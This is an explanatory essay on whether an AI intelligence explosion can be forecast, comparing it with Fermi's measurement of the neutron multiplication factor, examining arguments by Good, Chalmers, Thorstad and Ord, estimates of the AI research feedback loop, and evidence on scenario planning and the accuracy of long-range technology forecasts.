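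In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that uranium atoms were splitting. The following March, Szilard and Walter Zinn found at Columbia University that each split released about two neutrons. A group in Paris measured three and a half. Both figures were above one, but that did not guarantee a chain reaction, because neutrons can escape from the uranium or be absorbed by other atoms.

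The reproduction factor, k, of a nuclear chain reaction is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

Physicists can measure k while it is still below 1. Suppose they place a source that emits 1,000 neutrons a second in a pile of uranium with a k of 0.9. Those 1,000 neutrons produce 900 more, which produce 810, and so on, for a total of 10,000. The pile multiplies the source by 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99.

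In 1941 Enrico Fermi's team at Columbia built piles of graphite and uranium oxide that were far too small to sustain a reaction. By measuring how quickly the neutrons thinned out with distance from a source, they could calculate k, the neutron multiplication factor, for an infinitely large pile of the same design. It was 0.87, so that design would not have worked at any size. They obtained purer materials, and by July 1942 the figure was 1.007, which meant that a big enough pile would work.

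They built it in Chicago that autumn, one layer at a time. As they added layers, they plotted a quantity based on the reciprocal of the neutron count, which would fall to zero when k reached 1. From the plot, they predicted that this would happen at about the 57th layer. On 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place, they pulled out the last control rod and the reaction sustained itself.

Von Foerster also forecast population by extending a reciprocal to zero, but Fermi had much better reasons to trust his line. He knew what k depended on, he controlled the pile, and he extended the line only one layer at a time. He also didn't expect an infinite number of neutrons, because the multiplication formula no longer applies once k passes 1. The count then keeps doubling until someone reinserts the control rods.

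So the physicists had a mechanism, a threshold for success, and a quantity they could measure before crossing it. In 1933 Szilard had only the mechanism and the threshold. He had grounds to say that a chain reaction would work if a suitable element existed, but not that physicists would achieve one by 1942.

Fermi's team succeeded without knowing that the event had a precedent. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium ore at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago.

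### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good's argument also starts from a mechanism. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in every such activity could design better machines than they can. Good's conclusion that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion does not follow, because such a machine might still be unable to design one better than itself. Even if every machine designs a better one, the improvements may shrink. If they are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be 22% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection, that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find or if part of the process can't speed up.

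The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in 2010:

1. Before long, there will be machines as intelligent as people.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be machines more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be machines as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. He made every step conditional on no obstacle, such as a war or a decision to stop, getting in the way.

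Chalmers got from the second step to the third with what he called the proportionality thesis, which says that when a designer becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing intelligent systems always grows in proportion. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains don't dwindle to nothing. This supplies the threshold that Good left out. Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis was Alan Turing. He thought the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped design the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

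### Thorstad's objections

Turing's example is weak evidence for a thesis that has to hold over many generations of machines. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that it comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer, so intelligence is not the same as the ability to design machines.

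Thorstad thinks the intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down. One is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Research on computer chips also became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

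Yet Moore's law continued throughout that period because companies kept spending more on research. In an intelligence explosion, the machines themselves would do the extra research. Such an explosion therefore depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and Thorstad's figures show only that the difficulty grows.

Another of his reasons is that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous but the last tenth takes as long as before, the process is only ten times faster. This is a strong objection to infinite growth, but making AI research ten times faster would still be an enormous change. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, which assesses the recent criticism by philosophers, similarly finds the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but considers it credible that self-improvement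 could change AI systems quickly enough to affect their safety.

Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Such limits show that growth must stop somewhere, but not that it will stop soon. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Ord (2026), notes that a process might grow explosively for only a short time and still pass through a very wide range of capabilities.

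Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in their ratings.

This depends on the scale, however. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress looks steady in ratings and exponential in odds. His point is just as much a problem for people who believe in an explosion, because they can't cite an exponential curve as evidence if another reasonable scale would make it a straight line.

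Thorstad is right that advocates have to provide the evidence. Szilard's idea was extraordinary too, and physicists accepted it after measuring the neutrons.

### A model with a threshold

We can put the contest between research and difficulty into an equation. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces new technology, and Ord describes how others have since adapted it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. If AI systems do all the research and computing power stays the same, doubling A is like doubling the number of researchers.

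Two things happen when A doubles. The extra researchers speed up progress, though they may not double it because some of them duplicate each other's work. Progress is multiplied by 2^λ, where λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. At the same time, the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides progress by 2^β, where β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder. So

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

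where c is a constant. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before it. If λ is greater than β, the doublings get shorter, and if it is smaller, they get longer. The ratio λ/β plays the part of k, with a threshold at 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and λ is 0.75. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 1/(1 − 0.84), or about 6.3 years. If β is 1, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and A never reaches infinity. The table shows how long A would take to grow by various amounts:

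| Growth in A | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 3.6 years | 5 years | 7.3 years |
| About 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 5.2 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| About a million times (20 doublings) | 6.1 years | 20 years | 164 years |

The first row shows why these futures are hard to tell apart early on. After five doublings, the fastest case is less than four years ahead of the slowest, but after twenty it is more than 150 years ahead.

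Nobody expects A to become infinite. The equation assumes that each improvement helps with the next one immediately, but engineers have to design, train and test a new system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and shows that if it has a minimum, however short, A can't become infinite in a finite time. With β at 0.5, the sixteenth doubling of A would take 27 days and the thirtieth less than two and a half days. If a new generation took at least a month, growth would eventually be slower than the equation predicts, although A might already have grown more than 30,000-fold by then.

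Generation time was just as important in Fermi's pile, where k reached about 1.0006. Because k was above 1, the reaction would grow, but how quickly also depended on the generation time. Most neutrons from a splitting atom appear almost at once and cause the next split about a thousandth of a second later. If they all had, the reaction would have doubled roughly every second. But a small fraction, less than one in a hundred, appear several seconds late, and because k was so close to 1, the reaction couldn't grow without them. It doubled about every two minutes, which gave the physicists plenty of time to put the rods back.

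The model also leaves out gains in intelligence. A measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of researchers whose intelligence stays the same. Ord treats this as a lower limit on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. So although this is a model of an intelligence explosion, it doesn't describe the ever cleverer machines that Good wrote about.

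### How strong is the loop?

AI systems don't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI contributes. In their model, research makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research. If the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1, progress will keep accelerating even without more people or computing power.

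One estimate of what research achieves uses a 2024 finding that software efficiency triples every year. The leading companies' staff and experimental computing power have also been roughly tripling each year. Tripling the research effort therefore seems to triple efficiency, which puts λ/β in the simple model at 1, exactly the threshold.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests. When efficiency triples, the index rises by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple the research effort, which means each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

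Hardly anyone has measured how much each point adds to engineers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic said that its models made them about four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when researchers could not show that they helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which puts the strength of the whole loop at about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

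This conclusion is sensitive to the numbers. The engineers probably overestimated their gains. In another survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. But 9% is an average over the whole period. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

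The threshold could also be wrong, because it depends partly on one estimate of how fast efficiency grows, and Cunningham and colleagues list several others. One, for pretraining the largest models (the first and longest stage of training), is 2.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 18% a point. Another, for all the stages of training together, is tenfold. If we use that figure and research effort has still tripled each year, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the estimate of 9% and reverses the conclusion.

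Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who helped write the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they are least certain about the link between more capable models and faster progress in software.

Even if the loop passes the threshold, the acceleration might not spread far, because it needs AI systems to get better at AI research but not at running a hospital or building a bridge. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. Automating research also might not be enough by itself to transform the economy. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economists' models and find that growth speeds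 up dramatically when machines can do the work of producing goods, including more machines. Automating research would hasten this.

### Why this is harder than measuring k

A neutron is the same everywhere, but intelligence has no agreed unit, and some measures of it can mislead us badly. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. That time goes to infinity as the system approaches perfect reliability on some set of tasks. A graph of it then shows a singularity, even though the system is only getting every task in the set right.

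Another difficulty is that the strength of the loop may change as it approaches the threshold. Fermi's k changed too, but he understood why. Suppose an AI system spends half its computing power on each of two processes, and machines can improve only one of them. Even if they improve that process until it needs no computing power, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. Progress might speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. The loop could also strengthen suddenly if machines learned to do the last part of the research that still needed people.

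Ord raises the deeper problem that, once we allow curves other than the simple powers in the equation, we can't tell from any finite stretch of growth whether a process will explode, because that depends on what happens at levels it hasn't reached yet. A curve that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, with its growth rate continuing to rise steadily, never reaches infinity, though someone who saw those three months might think it was near. A forecast of a Singularity depends on the same pattern continuing through many doublings, whereas Fermi needed his plot to hold for only one more layer.

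Much of the evidence also comes from the companies that build the systems. In 1939, by contrast, rival groups in New York and Paris measured the neutrons independently and published their results, so physicists could compare them. No AI company has published how much of its research budget it spends on running AI researchers, which is one of the model's most important inputs. The estimate of 9% is based on what engineers said about their own employer's product, and a company that is raising money has a reason to report large gains.

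Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, though they admit that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both. We would learn much more about today's loop from such results than from any historical curve, but they could not show how strong the loop will be after ten more doublings.

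Forecasters of an intelligence explosion are therefore better placed than Szilard was in 1933, because they have a working system to experiment on, but worse placed than Fermi was in 1942. They have a mechanism, a threshold and rough measurements that fall on both sides of it. They can reasonably say that progress will accelerate if the loop passes the threshold, and will keep accelerating for as long as the loop stays above it, but they can't yet say when the loop will pass it.

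### From "if" to "then"

People easily forget the "if" in a claim like this. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described the mistake in "If and Then", a 2007 article about the ethics of nanotechnology. Someone says that if a technology became possible, it would have alarming consequences, and then discusses those consequences as if the technology were coming, although nobody has given any evidence that it is. Nordmann also objected that people's moral concern is limited, and that speculation diverts it from existing technologies that need it.

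If you think each of the three steps in Chalmers's argument is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only about 51%. After a long discussion of how to live with machines that are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, it is easy to forget the roughly 49% chance that at least one step fails.

Nordmann is right to criticize people who drop the "if", but his criticism isn't a reason to ignore every unlikely possibility. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that we can't set priorities by probability alone, because an unlikely event may matter more than a likely one. For example, Szilard assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret, years before he had any evidence that an element would work.

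Early in 1939 Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi urged Fermi to take the chain reaction seriously. Fermi called it a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked how remote, he said perhaps ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. They could take the bomb seriously without treating it as a fact, and within weeks both Szilard and Fermi were counting neutrons to find out whether a chain reaction was possible.

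## Does imagining the future teach us anything?

In 1932, a year before he thought of the chain reaction, Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about a war with atomic bombs. He later said he had kept his patent secret because he knew from Wells what a chain reaction would mean. The novel made him think about the consequences years before most physicists did, though it was no evidence that a chain reaction would work.

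People now write similar stories about the Singularity, such as *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of an intelligence explosion. Planners and management teachers have developed methods for learning from imagined futures, and psychologists have tested some of these methods.

### Scenario planning, backcasting and Theory U

Suppose a port's managers have to decide whether to build a bigger dock. In scenario planning, they first separate predictable factors, such as how many people will reach working age in the next 15 years, from uncertain ones, such as future trade barriers. *Scenario planning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that they then write several stories about the future, keeping the predictable factors the same in each and varying the uncertain ones. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four stories, and the managers ask how the dock would do in each. They hope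 to find a plan that works tolerably in all four.

Backcasting starts from an end state, usually a desirable one, and works back to the present. Suppose a city wants no petrol cars on its streets in 2050. If cars last about 15 years, the last petrol cars have to be sold by about 2035, so most streets will need chargers before then. This gives the city a list of things that must happen first, but it isn't evidence that they will happen. People can also work back carefully from an end state that nobody can reach.

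In a set of slides, Otto Scharmer, a lecturer at MIT, makes the bolder claim that people can learn from "the future as it emerges" as well as from past experience (Scharmer, 2012). Learning from experience is the familiar cycle in which people act, observe, reflect, plan and act again. He calls learning from the future "presencing", a blend of "presence" and "sensing". In *Addressing the Blind Spot of Our Time*, he describes it as a heightened state of attention.

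Scharmer's method is called Theory U because people go down one side of an imaginary U and up the other. According to u-school's *Our approach*, they go down by connecting with the world outside their own organisation. At the bottom they suspend their usual assumptions and let their "highest future possibility" come to them, and on the way up they try to make it real. In his slides, Scharmer asks people where they experience a world that is dying and where they experience one that wants to be born.

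A nurse who tried this might notice that some patients already run a better support group than the hospital does, which would be useful, but she would have learned it from the present. If a colleague sensed a different future emerging, they couldn't use the future to settle the disagreement. Scharmer drew on 150 interviews with entrepreneurs and innovators, which can show how such people describe their work but not whether equally attentive people fail just as often. Hines, a foresight teacher who has shared Theory U with his classes, wrote that it made conceptual sense but he hadn't worked out how to apply it.

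### Explaining a failure that hasn't happened

Prospective hindsight means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. The psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington tested it in 1989. Collins reports in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen.

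The study did not assess whether the reasons were good, and someone who gives 13 reasons instead of 10 may have added three bad ones. In 2007, however, the psychologist Gary Klein wrote that prospective hindsight made people 30% better at *correctly* identifying reasons, a discrepancy that Collins points out.

Klein recommended the premortem, in which a leader announces that a project has failed spectacularly and everyone writes down why. In one of his examples, a previously silent team member pointed out that some military planning software would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The team member probably knew this already, and the exercise made it easier to mention.

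A 2016 experiment that Collins describes is better evidence for the premortem than the 1989 study. In it, 101 programme managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real case, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred. Teams that did a premortem were better at identifying those problems than teams that brainstormed. But engineers know a lot about how weapons projects go wrong, and nobody has similar experience of Singularities.

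The premortem can also mislead people about causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that it reduced overconfidence but led people to blame their imagined failures on bad luck or the weather instead of their own skill or effort. An AI company imagining a disaster might similarly blame a rival.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

Imagining an event can also make it seem more probable. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did.

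Being told that something has happened has a similar effect. Fischhoff (2003, reprinted from 1975) reports that people who were told the outcome of an event judged that outcome more likely, whether or not the report was true, and were largely unaware that the report had influenced them.

Adding detail can make a story more convincing still. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in 1983. The average answer was 2.2%. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than a thousand people, and their average was 3.1%. But every such flood in California is also a flood in North America, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction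 fallacy. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a conference in 1982, some of them gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as much, for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

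Each forecaster saw only one version. This rules out an explanation that critics of such experiments offer, that people who see both versions may take "suspend relations" to mean "suspend relations without an invasion". A better explanation is that the invasion supplied a reason for the break that the other forecasters hadn't thought of. If so, the story taught the people who read it something, and perhaps the estimate for the simpler event was too low. We can't tell from the experiment which estimate was further from the truth.

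Imagining more scenarios doesn't always solve the problem. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to work through scenarios for the future of Canada, including the independence of Quebec. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to all the possible outcomes added up to more than 100%. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) also describes research in which people who read a second scenario moved their forecasts too far in the opposite direction.

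Adding a plausible event to a story about the Singularity may make the story more convincing but less likely to come true.

### Do scenarios make forecasts more accurate?

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, tested this directly. In the first year of the tournament, they randomly assigned 1,593 people to receive scenario training, probability training or no training, and to work alone or with various kinds of information from others. The training took about 45 minutes. Participants then answered forecasting questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and were scored on 85 of them.

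The scores measured how far the forecasts were from what happened, so lower was better. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scored 0.02 if it happened and 1.62 if it didn't. The table shows the average scores of people who worked alone, for forecasts made at different times before a question closed:

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
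| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the groups, scenario training worked better than no training, and probability training, which taught people to use reference classes and average several estimates, worked slightly better than scenario training. In *Better forecasting*, Collins puts the improvement at around 10% for both kinds of training over the four years of the project.

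This is evidence that some scenario work helps, but we don't know which part of the training helped. It taught people to imagine more possibilities, but also to avoid predicting too much change and to keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average and were mostly about familiar kinds of political events, so the result may not apply to a Singularity decades away.

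Wicke and colleagues checked whether forecasts people made in imagined scenarios came true. In December 2015 they asked 40 students in Turkey to imagine that the government had banned Syrian refugees from entering the country, and to describe what might happen in the next six months. Turkey made that decision a few weeks later. The researchers rated 98.5% of the students' 135 scenarios highly coherent, but only 44% of the 176 forecasts in the students' first scenarios came true in time.

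The study had no control group, so it can't show whether writing scenarios made the students more or less accurate. Many of the forecasts were also vague, which makes the 44% figure hard to interpret. Still, when nearly every story is coherent, readers can't use coherence to decide which forecasts to believe.

Scenario planners may reply that they aim to make better decisions, not accurate forecasts. Whether they achieve this is harder to test. Phadnis (2017) warns that we can't easily attribute a company's results to the way it made a decision, and doubts that any one study will show whether scenario planning works. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, reports that a version designed to make people expect surprises succeeded in a controlled experiment. But people can expect surprises without knowing what they will be.

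### What visions reveal about the present

In *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who works on assessing new technologies, argues that we learn hardly anything about the future from images of it, but a good deal about ourselves. He includes Kurzweil's visions among his examples. Because we can study only the images people have now, he suggests asking who made an image, for what purpose, and how much of it is knowledge rather than values, assumptions or speculation.

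These images can have large effects even if they never come true. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described a machine that could build almost any object atom by atom. Grunwald considers the idea scientifically refuted, though Drexler disputes this. Grunwald says it still influenced American funding for nanotechnology. West Germany spent about seven billion marks on a reactor at Kalkar that was supposed to help provide almost endless nuclear energy. Engineers finished the reactor, but it never produced electricity. We can learn from Kalkar what its supporters hoped for and its opponents feared, but not how Germany would get its power.

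Astronomers' predictions of the eclipse in 2090 are present images of the future, and we can learn a lot about 2090 from them. Grunwald therefore goes too far if he means that we can't learn about the future from any present image of it. His own distinction between knowledge and speculation helps explain why the eclipse predictions are informative. His questions are most useful for the parts of a Singularity forecast based on little knowledge, such as descriptions of what superhuman minds will want.

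Knowing why someone made a forecast doesn't show that it is false. A company may predict a Singularity to attract investors and still be right. If only a few people produce most visions of the future, studying those visions may teach us about those people rather than about society. *On "not having a future"* similarly argues that people who assess technology have paid too much attention to the visions of a small elite.

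### Learning from failed scenarios

*Understanding Errors. The Role of Mistakes in History and Future*, a post on the University of Turku blog, defends scenarios by comparing them with history. Historians once disagreed about whether the ancient Israelites had conquered Canaan or settled there peacefully. A later theory was that oppressed people inside Canaan had rebelled against their rulers. Most specialists now think the Israelites came mainly from Canaan itself. The post argues that failed scenarios don't discredit the study of the future, just as these failed theories don't make history worthless.

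Both kinds of failure can come from wrong beliefs about how the world works. Historians have more time to correct their accounts, but they can never go back and check whether they are right. Forecasters can eventually compare their predictions with what happens, which can reveal mistakes that might otherwise go unnoticed for a long time.

This is a good reason to keep failed scenarios and study them, but the test is often less clear than the comparison suggests. The post describes a scenario in which the pandemic leads to strange sporting results in the summer of 2020. Manchester City then lost to Lyon, but it is unclear whether that result was strange or whether the pandemic caused it. A planner who never said that a scenario would happen can also deny that its failure was a mistake.

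*Will the Future Understand Us?*, another post on the blog, asks how later generations could learn from our mistakes if they can't tell what we would have considered a mistake. Scenario writers can make this easier by recording which parts they believe and what would change their minds.

### Can an imagined future prove us wrong?

Events can't prove an imagined future wrong until its date arrives. In May 1942 Japanese officers played a war game to test their plan to attack Midway. According to a later account by two officers, an umpire's dice rolls sank two of Japan's aircraft carriers. The admiral in charge reduced the number of hits so that only one sank, and then let that carrier take part in the next stage. A month later Japan lost both carriers and two others in the real battle.

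A fire drill can reveal a locked gate because people try to use the real gate. In a story about the Singularity, the writer decides whether each obstacle can be overcome, so the story doesn't test whether it could be overcome in reality.

Imagination can still reveal a contradiction in our beliefs. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavy stones fall faster than light ones, the light stone should slow the heavy one down. But the pair weighs more than either stone, so it should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone. Galileo could therefore tell, without an experiment, that something was wrong with the belief.

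A forecaster may believe that millions of machines will be doing research by 2030 and also that there will be too little electricity to run them until 2035. She may not notice the conflict until she tries to write a story set in 2031. She then has to change one of the beliefs, though the story gives her no evidence about which is wrong. Other people can help by objecting to events in the story that she would have accepted.

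She could also imagine herself in 2046, explaining how a Singularity happened the year before, and then explain just as carefully why it didn't. In the first story, machines design better machines and governments leave them alone. In the second, good ideas get harder to find faster than the machines improve. She now has two hypotheses and an assumption about governments that she may not have noticed. She can measure whether progress speeds up as machines do more of the research, and ask other people to estimate how likely each story is. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a proposal from the research organisation RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus, combines scenario planning with forecasts from a crowd.

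But she could have written both stories whether or not a Singularity was coming, so neither is evidence that it will happen. If many careful people tried to write one of them and kept running into contradictions, that would be some evidence against it. If they succeeded, they would show only that they knew of nothing to rule it out.

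## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

In 1964, forecasters predicted that by 2000 automation would include "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no computer could hold a sensible conversation. Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as "high-IQ".

Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) uses this example to show how hard it is to check old forecasts. Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted to know how far it could rely on predictions ten or more years ahead. He could learn little from past ones. Many were too vague to judge, and some of the precise ones concerned figures that nobody had reliably collected. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their records hard to judge, because being right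 half the time is good for someone who claimed 50% confidence but bad for someone who claimed 90%.

Even an accurate forecast may show little skill. In 1980 forecasters expected a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, and it was about 6.1 billion. But extending the growth rate of the time, about 1.8% a year, would have given nearly the same forecast. Muehlhauser found that most old forecasts can't be compared with a simple method like this.

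### What the reviews found

A few researchers have graded large sets of old forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) graded predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020 and compared the result with earlier reviews by Fye and colleagues (2013), Albright (2002), and Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011).

| Review | Forecasts | Judging rule | Result |
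|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Dates for technological events | The event happened close to the forecast date | 38–39% correct up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Albright | Predictions from 1967 about technology in 2000 | Judged correct or not after the date | About 80% correct for computers and communications, under 50% for other fields |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 predictions from 1981 about mental health care in 2011 | The development did or did not happen, as predicted | 72% correct |
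| Kott and Perconti | 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 | A working version existed somewhere, with partial credit | Average score of 76% |

Fye and colleagues' 14% is much lower than Kott and Perconti's 76% partly because the two reviews used different rules. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. If someone predicted in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2010, it had to arrive between 2004 and 2016. They would have counted a technology that arrived in 2000 as a miss, but Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a success because they asked only whether it existed by the predicted date.

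Their rule was generous in other ways too. They took the predictions from five sources, including a novel, and left out any that were too vague to judge. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army graded the rest. A technology passed if, in any technologically developed country, a prototype had been tested successfully, someone was selling it, or anyone was using it even experimentally. One prediction was that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions, which Soviet tanks had already done in the 1980s.

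The review also didn't count technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, which Kott and Perconti consider a serious limitation. A set of forecasts could therefore score well and still have missed an important weapon. The sources also sometimes disagreed. Two expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on aircraft. Even knowing that the forecasts would score 76% on average, a reader in 2000 couldn't have told which of these to believe.

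The difference between fields is more informative, because Kott and Perconti applied the same rule to all of them. Predictions about sensors, communications and cyberwarfare scored 87% on average, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 65%. Albright had found a similar gap, and suggested that by 1967 computers and communications were already improving steadily enough for people to extend the trend. This is mildly encouraging for Singularity forecasts, which are mostly about computing, though predicting that computers will keep improving is much less ambitious than predicting a Singularity.

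### Forecasts over 25 years

Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions himself and asking for probabilities. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 turned out. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also estimated how likely various borders were to change.

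The researchers scored the forecasts by their squared errors, so lower scores are better. On nuclear weapons, experts averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. The experts also beat a formula that gave every country the same probability, even though the formula used the true frequency of new nuclear powers, which nobody could have known beforehand. On borders, experts did no better than non-experts (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

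Tetlock had earlier been more pessimistic. In a 2015 book, quoted in Muehlhauser's notes on Open Philanthropy's website, he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". The later study is some evidence against that, but it is small. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and most forecasters spent about an hour on all their nuclear estimates. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that a nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated the experts' advantage.

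The study covered events that happen slowly and have known warning signs, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. For example, Pakistan already had a nuclear weapons programme in 1988, and experts knew what earlier programmes had needed and how long they had taken. People forecasting a Singularity have no earlier cases to learn from.

### Why audits of the same person disagree

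The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis has claimed that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions were right, counting 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". The programmer Dan Luu graded the list that Diamandis cited and found 4 correct out of the 59 he could judge, or 7%.

Luu read each prediction literally and counted a near miss as a miss. Kurzweil expected telephones that translated between languages in the early 2000s, which Luu marked wrong because translation was nowhere near good enough then. A more lenient judge might give him credit because phones can do it now. Both judgments are defensible, depending on how much the date matters. Anyone planning a business in 2003 needed the date to be right, but a historian of ideas might care more about whether Kurzweil foresaw the technology.

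A forecaster's record can look much better or worse depending on how strictly the predictions are scored. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge's 2004 predictions four and a half out of nine when he read them literally, and seven or eight when he gave credit for getting the direction right.

Vague wording causes a different problem, because a judge must first decide whether a statement is a prediction at all. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, discusses an audit he commissioned from Arb Research of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. After he set aside ambiguous cases and near misses, slightly under half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions were right, and a little over a third of Heinlein's. But Luu found that Arb had marked as "unambiguously right" a statement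 that society "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity. Luu would have excluded it, because "may well" would have been true whatever happened.

Analysts can even get different results from the same grades. In 2020 volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 on a scale from true to false. Karnofsky reported that 12% were true, because 12% of all the volunteers' votes were for "true". Luu averaged the votes for each prediction and found that only three of the 105, or 3%, were true. Suppose ten people grade ten predictions, and each prediction gets one vote for "true" and nine for "false". A tenth of the votes are for "true", but most people would say that none of the predictions was true. Luu's method is better here, though a prediction that divides the volunteers is unlikely to count as true under it.

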